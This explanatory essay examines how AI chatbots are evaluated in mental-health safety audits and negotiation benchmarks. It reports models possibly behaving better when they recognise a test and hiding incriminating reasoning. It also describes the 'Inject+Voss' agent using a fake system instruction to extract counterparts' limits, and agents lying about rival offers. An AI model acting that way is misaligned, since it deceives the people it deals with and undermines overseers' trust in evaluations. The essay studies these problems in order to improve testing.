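The final version of *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, by Weilnhammer and colleagues, appeared in Nature Medicine in August 2026. The audit creates 30 users by combining five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, OCD and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want, such as confirmation of a belief, permission for a risky action or emotional closeness. One of these users is manic, wants to make large financial bets and invites the chatbot to share the excitement.

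Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users, with instructions to stay in character and steer the chatbot towards a safety failure. Every user talked to each of nine chatbots three times, with up to ten turns per conversation, making 810 conversations in total. Other instances of Claude rated every exchange and each whole conversation from 1 to 10 on 13 kinds of risk.

Chatbots behaved worst with users who had signs of psychosis or mania, and best with those who had OCD. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score for concerning behaviour, at 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02, and Grok 4 had the highest. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. Replies to psychologically healthy users who wanted the same six things were much less concerning, so the test wasn't just flagging everything.

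The models that played the user and judges in Claude Sonnet 4.5's audit thus came from its own developer. Weilnhammer and colleagues repeated the audit with GPT-5 in both roles, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose to 1.9. They say it still had the lowest score, but they compared its new score with the other models' scores from the original audit. Better evidence comes from GPT-5.2, which rescored all the original conversations and agreed closely with the Claude judge (r = 0.91).

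Scores rose as conversations went on, most steeply for mania and psychosis. Some conversations got worse gradually, others went wrong early and stayed that way, and some recovered. The rise in scores is the audit's main evidence that harm builds up, but the judge rated each exchange without seeing the earlier ones, so a rising score means that the individual replies got worse. It doesn't show that harmless-looking replies added up to something harmful, as they did for the man with the grey car. Only the ratings of whole conversations could detect that, and they mostly followed the average of the separate ratings (r = 0.87).

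The users' persistence probably explains part of the rise. In each conversation, the researchers went back to the first reply that scored 7 or more, if there was one. Rewriting the user's previous message to put less pressure on the chatbot greatly improved that reply. Among the eight chatbots in this experiment, 482 of 720 conversations (67%) had such a reply with at least one more exchange after it, compared with 2 of 90 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

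Replacing the bad reply itself with a safer one also improved what followed, but the effect was about a quarter as large relative to its variation. The benefit averaged about 0.4 points on the ten-point scale over the next five replies and didn't clearly fade. So an early mistake influences the rest of the conversation, but less than the user's next message does.

To check the ratings, 27 doctors scored 375 single exchanges. The judge's ratings correlated at 0.49 with a doctor's, and two doctors' ratings correlated at 0.41. If we take 0.41 as the reliability of one doctor, even a perfect judge would have reached only √0.41, or 0.64. The judge was therefore at least as reliable as a single doctor, but that is a modest standard, and none of the ten doctors who gave a specialty was a psychiatrist. Validation is thinnest for harm across whole conversations, which is the audit's main subject.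 The only human check there came from a psychiatrist who co-wrote the paper and rated 270 conversations (ICC = 0.73).

### How OpenAI tests for it

In October 2025, OpenAI described a network of nearly 300 doctors and psychologists who write ideal replies, rate its models' replies and advise on policy. Psychiatrists and psychologists in the network reviewed more than 1,800 model replies in serious mental health situations. They found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o.

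These experts agreed on 71% to 77% of verdicts. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, and how much depends on how often they called replies undesirable. Kappa, which corrects for chance, would be between 0.42 and 0.54 if each expert called half of the replies undesirable, but only between 0.09 and 0.28 if each called a fifth undesirable.

In OpenAI's automated tests on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, the share of replies that met the company's standards rose from 27% with the earlier GPT-5 to 92% with the update. Failures therefore fell by 89% in these tests, compared with OpenAI's estimate of 65% for difficult conversations from real use.

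How developers choose the conversations is one reason for caution about such tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that its tests consist of cases that existing models didn't yet handle well. This is a sensible way to find room for improvement, but it favours a new model, whose own weak spots may not be in the test. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* points out that fixed tests also become less useful once developers train on them.

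OpenAI now tests for danger that emerges gradually. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe replies in long conversations increased by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. It doesn't give the starting rates, so the 50% could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

ChatGPT can also use short "safety summaries" of earlier conversations, so that an innocent-looking request appears alongside what the user said days before. The summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy. This work covers only suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so it wouldn't cover the man with the grey car unless he threatened someone.

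The card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, reports clear gains on conversations about self-harm and violence where the danger usually isn't apparent from any single message. Astra also did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories of a test for users under 18, including emotional reliance. OpenAI runs its main tests without the additional safeguards in its products, so the tests measure the model alone, not all the protections ChatGPT users have.

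### Missed danger and needless alarm

A chatbot could catch every suicidal user by treating every sad message as an emergency, but many people would then stop telling it anything. A test that counts only missed danger rewards this overreaction. A judge that raises as many false alarms as *TherapyGym*'s would reward it too. Psychiatrists also disagree about how cautious a reply should be.

False alarms are hard to avoid because dangerous conversations are rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 1.2 million people according to Bentley and colleagues, have conversations that explicitly indicate possible suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, a million users would include 1,500 such people. If a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it will flag 1,350 people correctly and 9,985 by mistake, so only 12% of its alarms will be right.

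Whether that is acceptable depends on what the alarm does. If it makes the chatbot ask "Are you thinking about hurting yourself?", seven unnecessary questions for each useful one may be reasonable. If it ends the conversation or alerts a relative, it could do a lot of damage. Tests should therefore score the response as well as the detection, and include healthy users who are writing a crime novel or grieving for a parent. OpenAI checks for needless refusals and found that people had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the safety summaries.

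False alarms also distort estimates of how common a problem is. Suppose 0.05% of users indicate suicidal planning, and a detector flags all of them but also wrongly flags one in every thousand other users. The estimate will be about 0.15%, three times the true figure. OpenAI acknowledges that small differences in how it measures such rare events can change its estimates a lot.

### What a low harm rate establishes

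If a chatbot gets through 810 conversations without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.37% (3/810, at 95% confidence). In a million similar conversations, that rate would mean about 3,700 failures. To show that a chatbot fails less than once in 100,000 conversations, researchers would need about 300,000 conversations without a failure, and a judge that could be trusted on all of them.

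Even that would apply only to conversations like those in the test. The Nature Medicine audit gives each of its 30 users equal weight, although some kinds of user are surely much more common than others. To estimate harm in real use, researchers would have to multiply the failure rate for each kind of user by how common that kind is, then add the results. Nobody knows those frequencies well, and the failure rates come from users who were trying to cause failures.

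Weilnhammer and colleagues describe their results as a "risk floor". That is fair if it means that at least these kinds of failure exist, but not if it means a minimum for how often they happen, because real users may push less hard. But real conversations can also be riskier, since they may continue for months and the chatbot may remember earlier conversations, whereas the simulated ones in the audit stopped after ten turns.

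Claude Sonnet 4.5's low score against a determined simulated user is good evidence that it doesn't easily encourage a manic user within ten turns. But Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model of the same generation, failed in 97% of cases on *MHSafeEval*. The models differ, but the tests' thresholds and judges probably account for much of this contrast, so a harm rate means little unless the reader knows how the test defines harm.

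A model may also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. Simulated users are often too articulate, and a conversation that heads steadily towards a safety failure may look suspicious. Weilnhammer and colleagues found no conversation in which the chatbot recognised the audit, and the doctors considered most of the users' messages realistic. But the doctors saw only one message at a time, and a chatbot can recognise a test without mentioning it.

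Researchers sometimes check the reasoning a model writes before it answers for signs that it has detected a test. OpenAI does this for GPT-6 Astra and lists test awareness as a limitation of its alignment results. It also found that Astra can control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Although these findings come from general safety tests, they mean that in mental health tests too, reasoning that doesn't mention a test is weaker evidence that the model didn't detect one. A more direct check would be to repeat some conversations after telling the chatbot that they are a test. If its replies improve, the original score may depend on whether the chatbot took the user to be real.

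### Watching real conversations

Monitoring real use avoids the problem of unrealistic users and can follow a person across weeks of conversations. It can also reveal harms that nobody thought to simulate. But it counts only the harms it detects, so the reported harm rate will be too low if its classifier misses slowly growing delusions.

Clinicians could check this by reading conversations that the classifier didn't flag. Reading at random would turn up too few cases, since OpenAI estimates that only about one message in 10,000 shows possible signs of psychosis or mania. It would be better to read many conversations with high or medium scores and a few with low ones, then weight the results to match real use, as the DSM-5 field trials did with rare diagnoses. This would give an estimate of missed cases, though the readers would need users' permission or strong privacy protection.

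Developers could also release a safer version to a random half of users and compare how the two groups' conversations develop over the following weeks. They would have to count people who stop writing. If the man with the grey car disappears after the chatbot questions his suspicions, he may have talked to his sister or a doctor, or he may have found another chatbot that agrees with him. The logs would look the same in either case, so researchers would need to ask some users, with their consent, what happened next.

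## How is judgment measured in negotiation?

When researchers invent both sides of a negotiation, they know what each side wanted, so they can calculate exactly what each gained without asking anyone how it turned out. This makes negotiation easier to score than diagnosis or counselling, as long as the invented preferences cover everything that matters to the people involved.

### What can be calculated

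Suppose a buyer would pay up to 100 for a table and the seller would accept as little as 70. A deal creates a surplus of 30. If they settle at 80, the buyer gains 20 and the seller gains 10, so the buyer takes two thirds of the surplus. Another price would divide the surplus differently, but the total would still be 30.

With two issues, the total can change too. Suppose a tenant and a landlord are negotiating the move-in date and the length of the lease. The tenant gets 80 points for their preferred date and 20 for their preferred lease length, while the landlord gets 20 and 80. If they meet halfway on both issues, each gets 40 + 10 = 50 points. If the tenant gets their preferred date and the landlord gets their preferred lease length, each gets 80. To find this trade on purpose, at least one of them has to learn what the other cares about most, so the total partly measures elicitation.

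A deal is efficient if no other deal would make one side better off without making the other worse off. Meeting halfway is inefficient here because the trade is better for both sides. But an efficient deal can be very one-sided. If the tenant gets her way on both issues, she has 100 points and the landlord has none, but the deal is still efficient because any change would lower her score. In the sale of the table, every price from 70 to 100 is efficient.

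Many evaluations also report the deal rate, the share of negotiations that end in agreement. This is a poor measure on its own because a bad deal counts as a success. Suppose each item is worth 100 to the buyer. An agent that closes ten deals out of ten at an average price of 98 gains 20 in total, while an agent that closes eight at 80 and walks away from two gains 160 with a lower deal rate. If a seller needs at least 110, the right result is no deal, but an agent that pays 112 raises its deal rate and loses 12.

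A negotiator can also do well by making offers that are often rejected. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people, several language models and purpose-built statistical agents in the same trading games. The statistical agents gained the most, though the other players frequently rejected their aggressive proposals.

### Finding out where an agent goes wrong

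Zhang and colleagues designed their negotiation test, TERMS-Bench, to show why an agent does badly. The agent has up to ten rounds to buy or sell something. Its counterpart is a program with a private reservation price, a level of urgency and a stance, which can be conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. Fixed rules, with some randomness, determine when the program accepts an offer, makes a new one or walks away. A language model then puts each decision into words. The evaluator therefore knows everything the agent has to guess.

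Thirteen language models each played the same 1,800 negotiations. In a third of these, no price was acceptable to both sides. Six scores cover the agent's overall share of the surplus, how often it closed a possible deal, its share when it did, how often it agreed when it should have walked away, how wrong its guesses about the counterpart were, and how often it broke important rules such as its own price limit. These are some of the results, along with those of a simple program that always gave up 30% of the distance between its last offer and its limit:

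| Agent | Possible deals closed | Share of surplus per deal | Share of surplus overall | Error in guesses | Broke a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 70% | 69% | 0.222 | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 72% | 69% | 0.218 | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 64% | 64% | 0.271 | 0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 99.1% | 61% | 60% | 0.212 | 1.5% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 99.9% | 52% | 52% | 0.247 | 0.1% |
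| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 36% | 19% | 0.251 | 0% |
| Simple program | 99.9% | 39% | 39% | – | 0% |

The overall share is the deal rate multiplied by the share per deal. Doubao closed slightly more deals than Claude but took much less from each, so anyone who looked only at the deal rate would have picked the wrong agent and rated the simple program as highly as Doubao.

Models that guessed more accurately about their counterpart didn't always get better deals. Grok's guesses were the most accurate, yet it took less of the surplus than Gemini, whose guesses were the least accurate of all 13 models. The leading models' guesses also didn't improve as the negotiation went on, perhaps partly because easy negotiations end early, leaving the harder ones in the later rounds. Still, this is discouraging for agents that are supposed to learn about the other side by talking.

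To find the cause of a poor result, Zhang and colleagues gave the agents extra information. In one version, an agent received the best estimate of the counterpart's private state that could be calculated from the evidence so far. In another, it received the private state itself. The researchers then measured how much of the performance gap between the agent and a near-optimal strategy each step closed.

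GPT-4o-mini hardly improved even when it knew the counterpart's limit, so its problem was failing to use information, and better questions would not have helped. Claude Opus 4.7 gained almost nothing from the estimate, but with the full truth it did better than the reference strategy, which Zhang and colleagues had calculated only approximately. Claude's main difficulty was deciding what to do while uncertain.

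All 13 models also did slightly worse, by 1 to 6 percentage points of surplus, when the counterpart's messages contained real clues to its stance. Zhang and colleagues think friendly messages led agents to concede too much and pressure made them negotiate erratically.

An important limitation of TERMS-Bench as a test of conversation is that the counterpart's decisions appear to depend only on the offers it receives and their timing, not on anything else the agent writes. The agent can't get the program to reveal its limit by asking a clever question, or make it leave by insulting it. The test therefore measures how well an agent interprets another party's behavior, but not how well it gets that party to reveal information.

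### What counts as an offer?

In ordinary conversation, it can be hard to tell whether anyone has made an offer. If a seller writes "I could maybe do 85 if you collect it today", a scoring program may treat this as an offer, a hint or nothing. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) found that their software had made similar mistakes in recognising agreements, which made the difference between two models look much larger than it was. After they corrected these errors, the models' success rates in free conversation were about 97% and 93.3%.

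*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by separating offers from talk. The agents can write whatever they like to each other, but they must use one command to make a binding offer and another to accept or reject it. A computer can then calculate every gain and loss without interpreting the messages.

Five models, all from 2025 or earlier, each played buyer and seller against every model, including themselves, in a total of 15,000 negotiations. OpenAI's o3 did best in both roles. It took 77% of the surplus as a seller and 47% as a buyer, and still closed the most deals in each role. As a seller, it typically opened at three times its minimum price, compared with about twice for the others, and then made large concessions. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer and took just 24% of the surplus,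 yet it also closed the fewest deals.

Bergemann and colleagues conclude that opening aggressively and then making measured concessions works best. Five models are too few to establish this as a rule. The instructions to every agent already recommended aggressive opening offers, so o3 may simply have followed that advice more closely. Sellers also took most of the surplus in nearly every pairing, partly because they named the first price, so testing a model only as a seller would overstate its negotiating ability.

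In a third of the negotiations, the seller's minimum was above the buyer's maximum, so any deal meant a loss for at least one side. GPT-4.1 accepted such a loss in 2.3% of its negotiations as a seller, but in 11.5% when the buyer was o3. The deal rate would count these deals as successes for both agents.

Bergemann and colleagues also trained two smaller models to negotiate. Imitating a stronger model's negotiations roughly doubled their share of the surplus but made them close fewer deals. Further training by trial and error restored the deal rate but lost some of the surplus. The researchers blame the reward, which didn't distinguish between sensibly walking away and accepting a loss.

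### Comparing agents with ideal bargainers

An agent's share of the surplus doesn't show how well it could have done. To measure that, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) compares agents with a solution from game theory. In its supply-chain negotiation, a buyer and a seller have to agree on a quantity and a total payment, but only the buyer knows how strong demand for the product is. A buyer who expects strong demand has a reason to act as if demand were weak, because the seller might then accept a lower payment.

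The benchmark is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side plays its best strategy given its beliefs and the other side's strategy, and updates those beliefs from the offers it sees. Two such bargainers would need an average of 1.25 rounds to agree.

Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between agents based on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time and, ignoring losses from delay, achieved 95.4% of the possible surplus. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, and contracts in this game lose value with each round. At a loss of 10% per round, for example, a contract worth 100 in the first round is worth only 81 in the third. Delay destroyed 21% to 34% of the possible surplus, depending on the rate at which contracts lost value.

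Liang and Xu treat that loss as a stress test. It shouldn't be read as a forecast for real companies, since AI agents can exchange several offers in less time than a buyer needs to read one. But their prompts stated the cost of delay, so it is fair to ask whether the agents took that cost into account.

The weakest models also signed contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for mid-level models and zero for the best ones. Liang and Xu recommend that companies using weaker models automatically check every contract for profitability, which seems an easy precaution.

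However, departing from the equilibrium isn't always a mistake, because the equilibrium strategy is best only against someone who also follows it. If a seller always drops the price after three refusals, a buyer may do better by refusing three times than by settling at once. TERMS-Bench avoids this problem by calculating a strategy against its own counterpart, but that strategy applies only to that counterpart.

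An agent's share also depends heavily on its opponent. When both sides used the same model, the buyer took on average 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. A high buyer's share could mean that the model is good at buying or bad at selling. Matches between different companies' models suggest that Qwen is bad at selling, since its best model kept only 27% of the surplus as a seller. Liang and Xu argue that the choice of provider therefore has a major effect on who gets the money. But the buyer's share ranged from 53% to 91% among the Qwen models alone, so a company would do better to test the particular model it plans to use.

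### A score based on human choices

Shoppers care about more than price. Someone who wants a camera for wildlife photography may prefer to pay 400 for the right one than 250 for one that can't focus on a moving bird. Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, try to capture this in AgoraBench, a set of simulated markets with complications such as monopolies, payment by instalments and sellers who may lie. They score buyers with a formula called MERIT:

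MERIT = 1.01 × surplus share + 0.88 × discount + 1.10 × product match

The surplus share is the buyer's, as before. The discount is how far the price fell from the seller's first asking price towards the seller's cost, where 1 means it fell all the way to cost. The product match is a computed estimate of how similar the purchase is to what the buyer wanted.

Suppose the seller of the table first asks for 120 and its cost is 70. A price of 80 then gives the buyer a surplus share of 20/30, a discount of 40/50 and a product match of 1, for a MERIT score of about 2.49.

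To set the three weights, Oh and colleagues had 180 people choose the better negotiation in each pair they were shown. MERIT predicted their choices better than profit alone did, scoring 0.80 against 0.68, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When two negotiations concern the same product at the same asking price, MERIT and profit always rank them the same way, because both rise as the price falls. MERIT's advantage therefore probably comes mostly from comparisons between different products, which supports the idea that people care about getting the right product.

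Including the discount is more questionable. If the seller of the table had first asked for 150 and still settled at 80, the buyer would have paid the same price for the same table, but the MERIT score would be 2.55. This may reflect how people feel, since many shoppers enjoy a large discount. But Oh and colleagues also use MERIT as feedback to improve negotiating agents, and an agent that learns to pursue discounts could favour sellers who inflate their asking prices.

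The participants were also judging other people's purchases, so they didn't have to use the product or deal with the seller afterward. Their choices show what people think a buyer should achieve, which may differ from what they would want for themselves.

### What the numbers leave out

In all these tests, researchers decide in advance what each side wants. Real negotiators may form some of their preferences during the talks, as Slovic's gamblers seem to have done when they named their prices. A tenant may not realise that she would pay more rent for a quiet room until she hears about the neighbours. If her priorities change, researchers can't score the agent negotiating for her against the original ones.

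People also care about fairness. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or leaves both with nothing. Someone who refuses 10 out of 100 gets no surplus and would look incompetent on a bargaining benchmark. But they may have decided that avoiding an insulting deal was worth more than 10.

Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu (2006), in *What do people value when they negotiate?*, studied such concerns directly. They asked 103 students, members of the public and experienced negotiators what had mattered to them in past negotiations. The answers fell into 20 categories, which negotiation experts sorted into four groups:

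- feelings about the terms of the deal;
- feelings about oneself, such as whether one lost face;
- feelings about the process, such as whether it was fair;
- feelings about the relationship, such as trust in the other person.

The researchers turned these into a questionnaire called the Subjective Value Inventory. Its results can differ sharply from the economic ones. In experiments cited by Curhan and colleagues, people who focused on an ambitious target tended to get better deals but feel less satisfied with them. Negotiators also rarely learn what the other side would have accepted. The buyer of the table may be delighted with a price of 95 because she doesn't know the seller would have taken 70.

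One reason to measure satisfaction, even though it can be so uninformed, is that it may affect later negotiations. In *The objective value of subjective value*, Curhan, Elfenbein and Eisenkraft (2010) had people negotiate twice. Those who felt better about the first negotiation did better in the second, both individually and jointly, even after the researchers controlled for first-round economic results. They were also more likely to want to negotiate with the same person again, which their first-round economic results didn't predict.

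This is good evidence that a score for a single deal can miss something of economic value. It doesn't quite show that the good feelings caused the later success, because people who enjoy negotiating may both feel better in the first round and perform better in the second. But even if the feelings don't affect skill, a buyer is worse off when a supplier doesn't want to negotiate again.

Researchers could assign points for a good relationship, as they do for a lease. They would then have to decide how many points it was worth compared with the money, which is often the judgment a negotiator has to make.

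### The MIT competition

The largest test to include subjective value is an online competition that MIT researchers ran in February 2025. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) report in *Advancing AI Negotiations* that 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for AI agents, which then took part in 180,098 negotiations. In the final round, each agent negotiated with every other agent over the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer.

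The organisers scored how much an agent gained for itself, how much the two sides gained together, how the counterpart felt about the negotiation, and how few messages it took. For the chair, they measured an agent's gain against its best alternative, such as selling to a used-furniture shop at a stated price. An agent that walked away scored zero, and a seller that accepted less than the shop would pay scored below zero.

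Agents whose instructions emphasised warmth did better on average for themselves, created more joint value and left their counterparts more satisfied. Many participants had expected ruthless agents to win, according to Walsh in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) reports that an agent called "The Art of the Deal" was told that only winning mattered, and it struggled because other agents kept walking away.

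Warm agents had an advantage because they reached more deals. Vaccaro and colleagues found that warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones in multi-issue negotiations that ended in agreement. Dominant agents earned more from each deal but more often failed to reach one.

Every agent in the competition ran on GPT-4o-mini, which closed barely half of the possible deals in TERMS-Bench. For a model that often fails to reach agreement, anything that keeps the other side talking is valuable. Most of the other models in TERMS-Bench closed more than 97% of possible deals, so warmth may help them much less. Jared Curhan, who worked on both the questionnaire and the competition, adds in Walsh's article that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives and can't walk away.

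The satisfaction scores also came from AI agents, which filled in the Subjective Value Inventory as if they were people. Vaccaro and colleagues found that these scores had a correlation of 0.576 with human ratings, and they suggest that their findings extend to negotiations involving humans. That is too optimistic, because the correlation leaves two thirds of the variation in the human ratings unexplained. Simulated negotiators may also be unrealistic in other ways, as simulated patients are.

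### Deception can raise the score

Suppose the buyer and seller of the table would normally settle at 85, for a gain of 15 each. The buyer's agent falsely says that another seller has offered an identical table for 76, and the seller comes down to 77. The buyer's gain rises to 23 and the seller's falls to 7. The deal is still efficient, the deal rate is unchanged, and the agent's share of the surplus has risen from 50% to 77%. By every measure of surplus described so far, the lie counts as good judgment.

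One of the agents that gained the most value for itself at the MIT competition used a more technical form of deception. "Inject+Voss" sent its counterpart what looked like a system instruction to list three offers, from its opening bid to its final one. It added that the answers "will not be visible to me, so be as honest as possible". Inject+Voss then used the answers to push for a better price.

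This showed in the satisfaction scores, where Inject+Voss was among the bottom 12% of agents on how its counterparts felt, which lowered its overall ranking. But deception lowers these ratings only if the counterpart notices or otherwise dislikes it. The seller who believed the story about the other table might give the buyer's agent full marks for honesty. An evaluator could tell the seller the truth, ask for the rating again, and measure the difference.

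Warmth can be a tactic too. Another successful agent, "Therapist 2.0", had instructions to put rapport above everything else and behave like a therapist, but also to use whatever it learned by listening to get as much as possible out of the deal. This doesn't require lying, and its counterparts were satisfied. But if a person confides that she has to sell quickly because of a divorce, and the agent uses this to lower its offer, she may no longer be satisfied once she finds out why it was so sympathetic.

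In their supply-chain study, Liang and Xu found that the level of patience stated in the prompts had by far the largest effect on who got the surplus, and they suggest that a company can choose this setting to suit itself. In their game, each side knows how much the other loses from delay. But if a company gains by having its agent appear more patient than the company is, the other side concedes because of a false belief.

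A major advantage of assigned values is that the evaluator can check whether an agent's claims about them are true. If a buyer's agent has a limit of 100 and writes "I can't go above 75", a program or a person can compare the statement with the agent's private instructions. The main scores in TERMS-Bench, AgoraBench and the studies by Bergemann and by Liang and Xu don't penalize such false statements, but the researchers could add this check fairly easily.

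Evaluators would have to decide which statements matter. Declining to reveal one's limit is ordinary discretion, and most people would expect some bluffing about it in a market. Inventing a rival offer is worse, and hiding a car's faulty brakes could kill someone. Reporting these separately would be more informative than combining them into one honesty score.

Outcome measures can't replace this check even when honesty is in a model's interest. Albayaydh and Zhao had two models bid in a type of auction where the best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to you. One model did this in all 30 auctions. The other did it in only one, although its bids were usually close to the item's worth. The item went to the right bidder every time, so an efficiency measure would have shown no difference between the models.

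### Is the agent loyal to its client?

An agent can also fail the person it represents. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a buyer who wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone that normally costs about $1,000. The buyer's agent negotiated a discount and bought the phone for $900. Under the MERIT formula, the agent would get full marks for finding the right product and some credit for the discount, even though it spent $400 more than the buyer wanted.

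A client can also lose money in ways that are hard to notice. According to the same article, buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more than they would have if both sides' agents had been equally capable, which is about $20 on a $1,000 phone. Liang and Xu describe a similar pattern in Anthropic's Project Deal, where Claude agents traded real belongings on behalf of employees and the more capable agents bought for less and sold for more.

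Loyalty also includes keeping secrets. The agents that answered Inject+Voss revealed their clients' positions because a message told them to. An evaluator can test for this by having the counterpart ask for the reservation price in several ways, including fake instructions, and counting how often the agent reveals it. But an agent that reveals nothing will do badly in the tenant and landlord negotiation, where the two sides can find the better deal only if someone says which issue matters more. A loyal agent therefore has to judge which facts will help its client if the other side knows them.

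Rewarding agents for the other side's satisfaction creates a conflict of interest. A buyer's agent could please the seller of the table by paying 95. The seller would get 25 of the 30 points of surplus and would probably think very well of the agent. The high price might be worth paying if the buyer hopes to get rare furniture from the same seller for years, but it's a waste of money if they will never meet again. The agent can't tell which situation it is in without asking its client.

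It therefore makes sense to include the client in the test. Before the negotiation, researchers could record the client's limits, priorities, and any tactics the client would be ashamed to have used. Afterwards, they could show the client the transcript and the price, reveal what the other side would have accepted, and ask whether the client would send the same agent again. Some clients will forgive a lie that saved them $50, so the researchers should also ask the person on the other side the same question.
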